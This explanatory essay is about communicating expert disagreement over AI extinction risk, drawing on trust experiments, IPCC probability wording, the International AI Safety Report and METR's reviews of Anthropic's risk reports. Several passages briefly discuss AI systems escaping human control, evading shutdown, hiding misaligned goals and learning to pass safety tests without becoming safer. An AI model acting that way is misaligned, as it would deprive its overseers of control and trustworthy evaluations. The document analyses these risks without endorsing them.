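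## What does an honest account of expert disagreement contain?

An honest account of expert disagreement sets out the exact claim, what experts agree on, how widely their estimates vary and why. It also covers what each side stands to gain, what would change its mind and what the dispute means for decisions people face now. Experiments support including some of these parts, while only reasoning supports including the others. Nobody seems to have tested a complete account on a contested risk, but researchers at Cambridge have tested something similar on vaccines and nuclear power.

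### Do balanced messages cost trust?

People who write to persuade usually leave out evidence against their conclusion. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested the effect of including it. They took persuasive messages based on British government and health service texts and rewrote them to follow five rules from an earlier article by Blastland and others: inform rather than persuade, offer balance but not false balance, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and answer common misperceptions in advance. Because of the last rule, a balanced message can still flatly correct a misperception.

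In April 2021, researchers recruited British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. A persuasive message described the vaccines simply as safe and effective. A balanced one presented vaccination as a personal choice and reported how well the vaccines worked, how often side effects occurred and what remained uncertain. The second experiment, with 1,034 adults, compared two messages about building a nuclear power station. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7.

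| Subject | What participants rated | Persuasive message | Balanced message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | The information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Vaccines | Its producers | 5.16 | 5.28 |
| Nuclear power | The information | 4.70 | 4.92 |
| Nuclear power | Its producers | 4.35 | 4.63 |

The differences in the vaccine experiment could be due to chance, but those in the nuclear power experiment probably are not. Most participants in the vaccine experiment already thought the vaccines were safe and effective, which may be why the averages there hardly differed. In both experiments, people who were sceptical of vaccines or nuclear power at the start trusted the balanced message and its producers more than the persuasive ones, and they mentally argued against the balanced message less. The vaccine sceptics also reported less anger after reading it. Only the most enthusiastic supporters of vaccination,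 about 14% of the sample, found the persuasive version slightly more trustworthy.

People who read the persuasive message about nuclear power supported the new plant more than those who read the balanced one, even though they trusted their message less. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive message had raised it or the balanced one had lowered it. Willingness to get vaccinated did not differ between readers of persuasive and balanced messages.

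For an article about AI extinction, the sceptics are the readers who doubt its conclusion. If the pattern carries over, readers worried about extinction would trust a balanced article more than one that calls their worry a myth. But both persuasive messages argued for something, and their balanced versions expressed uncertainty mainly as numerical ranges. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have found messages less credible when they include conflicting information, as any account of an expert dispute must.

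### The exact claim, and what nobody disputes

"AI could wipe out humanity" gives no date and doesn't say whether a permanent loss of control would count. The forecasts described earlier show that the same experts can give a catastrophe very different odds depending on the deadline. Vaccine campaigns had a similar problem. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses "90% effectiveness of the vaccine" as an example of a statement that omits essential information. The figure means that vaccinated people had 90% fewer cases than comparable unvaccinated people, but someone who hears it might think that 90% of vaccinated people are protected and the other 10% will fall ill. A "5% chance of AI doom" likewise omits the deadline and what counts as doom.

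Once the claim is clear, a writer can separate what experts dispute from what they agree on. Readers who hear only about the dispute may assume that experts disagree about everything, including whether anyone should study the problem. Stating what they agree on also shows which decisions don't have to wait for the dispute to end.

### The spread of opinion, and where it came from

A median alone doesn't show how much the experts' estimates differ, but if a writer quotes only the highest and lowest estimates, readers may imagine two equal camps. A writer can avoid both problems by giving the median along with a figure for the upper part of the range, such as the estimate that a quarter of respondents met or exceeded.

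Readers also need to know who answered the survey and when. People who chose to attend an event about AI risk gave far higher estimates than AI researchers did, and a headline about "experts" could describe either group if some attendees had relevant degrees. A survey from 2023 also cannot reflect what researchers have learned from newer models.

When most experts lean one way, a writer should tell readers so. The weight-of-evidence experiments showed that this can keep people from overrating a lone dissenter. On human extinction from AI, a writer can say that most researchers surveyed consider it unlikely, which describes the balance of opinion without implying that the minority's concern is baseless.

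### How likely, and how sure?

The IPCC asks its authors to judge *likelihood* and *confidence* separately. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. Confidence is how much the authors trust a finding, given the quality and consistency of the evidence and how much experts agree. Someone about to toss a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with very low confidence, and should change that estimate a lot after watching one of them train.

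IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high". They also use likelihood terms with numerical meanings: "likely" means at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. In these terms, a disaster on the scale of human extinction, which had a median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey, would be "very unlikely", with low confidence. Someone who treats an unmeasured risk as zero is confusing low confidence with low likelihood.

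Many readers do not interpret the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC does. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The answers often differed from the IPCC's definitions, even when people had those definitions available, and people's views on climate change influenced how they read the terms. Writing the numerical range next to the term brought their answers closer to the IPCC's meaning. In 2014 Budescu and others reported similar results from 24 countries. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they would tend to overestimate a risk that a writer called "very unlikely".

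AI companies use such words too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the possibility that a model has severe misaligned goals that nobody has noticed and that affect its behaviour everywhere. The section headings call this "very unlikely" and call catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader of those headings might take the first phrase to mean 10% and the second to mean a 55% chance of preventing the harm. Her estimate of the risk would be

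10% × 45% = 4.5%.

Another reader might take them to mean 1% and 75%, which gives

1% × 25% = 0.25%.

Both readers accepted every word, but the second estimate is one-eighteenth of the first. If the words had come with numbers, the readers would at least have known what estimate they were accepting.

### Why experts differ, and what they stand to gain

Readers who get no explanation for a dispute tend to supply their own, and many will suspect incompetence or bias. Experts disagree about AI risk in large part because the evidence is hard to interpret. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent and notes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether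 a good score means that training has made the model safer or has taught it to do well on the tests. Two competent researchers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same score.

An account should also mention what the people quoted stand to gain or lose. Scientists sometimes worry that such openness will reduce trust in them. Hicks and Lobato repeated an experiment on scientists who disclose their values and found no evidence that disclosure generally reduces trust, although the scientist's conclusion did affect it. This is only partly reassuring, because disclosing that one values public health differs from disclosing that one owns shares. In the experiments on dissenting experts described earlier, readers mostly ignored a bare statement of vested interest. "She sells AI services, and a slowdown would cost her company money" is therefore more useful than "she has links to industry",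 because readers can see which way the interest might bias her.

### What would change their minds, and what to do meanwhile

Listing the cruxes lets readers see whether each side's view depends on evidence and which news to look out for. A writer shouldn't promise that resolving them will narrow the disagreement much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 project, resolving one of the best short-term cruxes could be expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between worried and sceptical forecasters.

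Naming evidence that could still emerge might also limit the loss of trust if a claim is later revised. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented announcement from a health authority that a new vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. The authority either admitted uncertainty or did not, and the findings later changed. Admitting uncertainty protected trust in the authority. Other experiments with vaccine messages, described earlier, had similar results.

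Readers also need to know which decisions depend on the dispute. Experts whose estimates differ widely may still favour the same cheap precautions, and a writer can point this out without recommending a policy.

### How the International AI Safety Report describes the dispute

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had to describe this disagreement for governments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change the world far more gradually.

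The section on loss of control defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly" and explains the disagreement by separating three conditions. AI systems would need the capabilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Some sceptics think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. This is a good explanation because readers can see which condition a given sceptic doubts. If the capabilities appear, a sceptic who doubted them should change her mind, but one who relies on monitoring need not.

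The section does not give probabilities or the share of experts who hold each view. It attributes one view to "some experts" and another to "others", which would be true of both an even split and a field divided 97 to 3. Bengio and colleagues may have had good reasons to leave the numbers out, because survey answers depend so much on the question. But a legislator will not learn from the section that the median researcher in 2023 gave a non-negligible probability, or that a large minority gave a much higher one.

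Bengio and colleagues describe the tradeoff in using AI in critical infrastructure without recommending a choice. Keeping AI out could sacrifice benefits, while allowing it in could increase the danger if safeguards turn out to be inadequate. They call the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may choose ineffective measures and governments that wait may leave people exposed.

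They state flatly that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control. They used evidence published before December 2025, so the claim describes systems at the end of that year. They reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May 2026, one model had reached about three hours on a similar measure. Any statement about what AI can't do should therefore give the cut-off date of its evidence.

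### What two opposing camps could agree on

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by people with very different expectations of AI. Three of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario wrote it with Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades. Some of the group had met that July at a two-day workshop, where they looked for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

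They list eleven points of agreement. They all think that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if, within a decade, somebody built and deployed "strong AGI", meaning AI that could do virtually everything people can at least as well and more cheaply.

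The remaining dispute is partly about how fast AI will progress. The *AI 2027* forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI and expected progress to accelerate sharply once AI automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow feedback from the real world to limit the pace, but they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this is more likely if AI systems begin to improve themselves. The two sides also disagree about whether other safeguards can compensate if alignment fails. The *AI 2027* forecasters think those safeguards will stop working as AI becomes more capable than people.

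The statement doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe, so readers can't tell how much the two sides disagree about extinction. Agreeing about the next few years doesn't mean they agree about the next fifty, and averaging their positions would give a view that neither side holds. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground between them.

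Predictions that both sides share can also be wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction was wrong by late 2026, when an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Agreement between people with opposing views is still better evidence than agreement among allies.

### The same conclusion for different reasons

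Experts can also agree on a conclusion but disagree about the evidence for it. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

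A journalist could truthfully write that Anthropic and METR agree the risk is low, but that would leave out the part of their dispute that matters most for the future, which is why the risk is low. If good training and safeguards keep it low, a more capable model with the same protections might be just as safe. If weak capabilities keep it low, the risk will rise as models improve, unless the protections improve too.

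The review also shows how to disclose the limits of an assessment. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight and say they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Readers still can't check everything, because examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review also covers only one company's models at one time, so it can't settle whether AI poses an extinction risk in general.

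METR faced heavier restrictions a few weeks later when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it contained confidential information that could help other developers. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot evaluate the missing evidence, but they know it exists and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

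In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A single word such as "safe" or "dangerous" could not convey both findings.

### Rewriting the myth

The invented item from the beginning reads "Myth: AI will wipe out humanity. Fact: AI is a tool, and people decide what it does." Many writers would also call the weaker claim "AI could wipe out humanity" a myth. That claim isn't plainly false, so a flat correction has to address the false claims around it, such as that experts agree AI will kill everyone or that no serious researcher thinks it might.

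The replacement "fact" has to go, because whether future AI will remain a tool is part of the dispute.

A headline-length version could read:

> **Could AI wipe out humanity? Most researchers surveyed think it unlikely, but experts disagree widely**

A paragraph-length version could read:

> Experts do not agree that AI will wipe out humanity, but some serious researchers think it could. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, with no deadline. At least half said 5% or less, but at least a quarter said 19% or more. Most researchers invited did not reply, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Experts disagree about how capable AI will become, whether it will pursue harmful goals and whether people could stop it. AI companies may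 gain from making their products sound powerful, but may lose money if governments slow them down. There would be more reason to worry if AI systems began to evade serious attempts to shut them down, and less if far more capable systems stayed under control for years. In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but they were divided over how fast AI should advance. In a more recent survey, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI.

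The headline is accurate even though the survey question covered both extinction and permanent loss of power, because anyone who gave the two combined a 5% chance must give extinction alone 5% or less. The headline uses "unlikely" without a number, although Budescu's experiments support including one. But adding "5%" would probably lead people to remember a 5% chance of extinction, which the survey did not find, so the number is better left to the paragraph.

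Not every feature of the item has the same support.

| Feature | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Flat correction of false claims about experts | Tested | Corrections usually lower belief in false claims, especially with an explanation |
| Stating where most experts stand | Tested on lopsided questions | Helps readers discount a lone dissenter |
| Numbers for probabilities | Tested on climate statements | Readers' interpretations move closer to the intended meaning |
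| Spread of estimates | Partly tested | Ranges around official statistics cost little trust, but rival forecasts may cost more |
| Weaknesses of the evidence | Partly tested | Kerr and colleagues tested this together with four other changes |
| Interests | Partly tested | Readers often ignore a bare disclosure, and nobody has tested this wording |
| Reasons for the disagreement | Reasoned | Readers otherwise have to guess |
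| What would change the estimate | Reasoned | Shows readers which news matters |
| What experts want done | Reasoned | Separates the odds from the decision |

Testing the parts separately can't show how readers would respond to the whole item. They might skip half of it, or the admission that nobody can calculate the chance might make them ignore the figures that follow.

### Is it too long?

The paragraph describing the disagreement is about ten times as long as the myth it replaces, but most lists of ten myths would not need ten such paragraphs. Only contested items need the extra space. "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" can keep its one-line correction because experts do not disagree about it. A writer who has no room to explain a contested item can leave it off the list.

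A balanced message also doesn't have to be longer. In the nuclear power experiment, the two messages were similar in length and readability, and participants found them about equally easy to read. The balanced vaccine message was longer and took slightly more effort to read, but people said they understood it equally well. If a writer has room for only two sentences, the survey question and the spread of answers are probably the ones to keep, because together they show that most estimates are low but many are not.

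### Will readers just take the half they like?

A reader who wants reassurance may remember "5% or less", and one who is already frightened may remember "19% or more". This worry has some support. In one experiment described earlier, reports of a scientific dispute pushed supporters and opponents of vaccination further apart. Dries and colleagues, however, found no such effect when they reported uncertainty without presenting two sides. An account of expert disagreement resembles the reports used in both experiments, so its effect on people with strong views is hard to predict.

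When a writer calls a disputed risk claim a myth, people who already dismiss the risk can accept that verdict without looking further, and people who are worried can dismiss the writer. Vague wording probably makes matters worse. Readers in the climate experiments interpreted words partly according to their politics, and precise numbers leave less room for such interpretation.

A writer can also make selective quotation harder by putting both figures in one sentence, as the rewritten item does. An AI company could still quote only "at least half said 5% or less", and a campaigner only "at least a quarter said 19% or more", but anyone who looked up the original sentence would see what they had left out.
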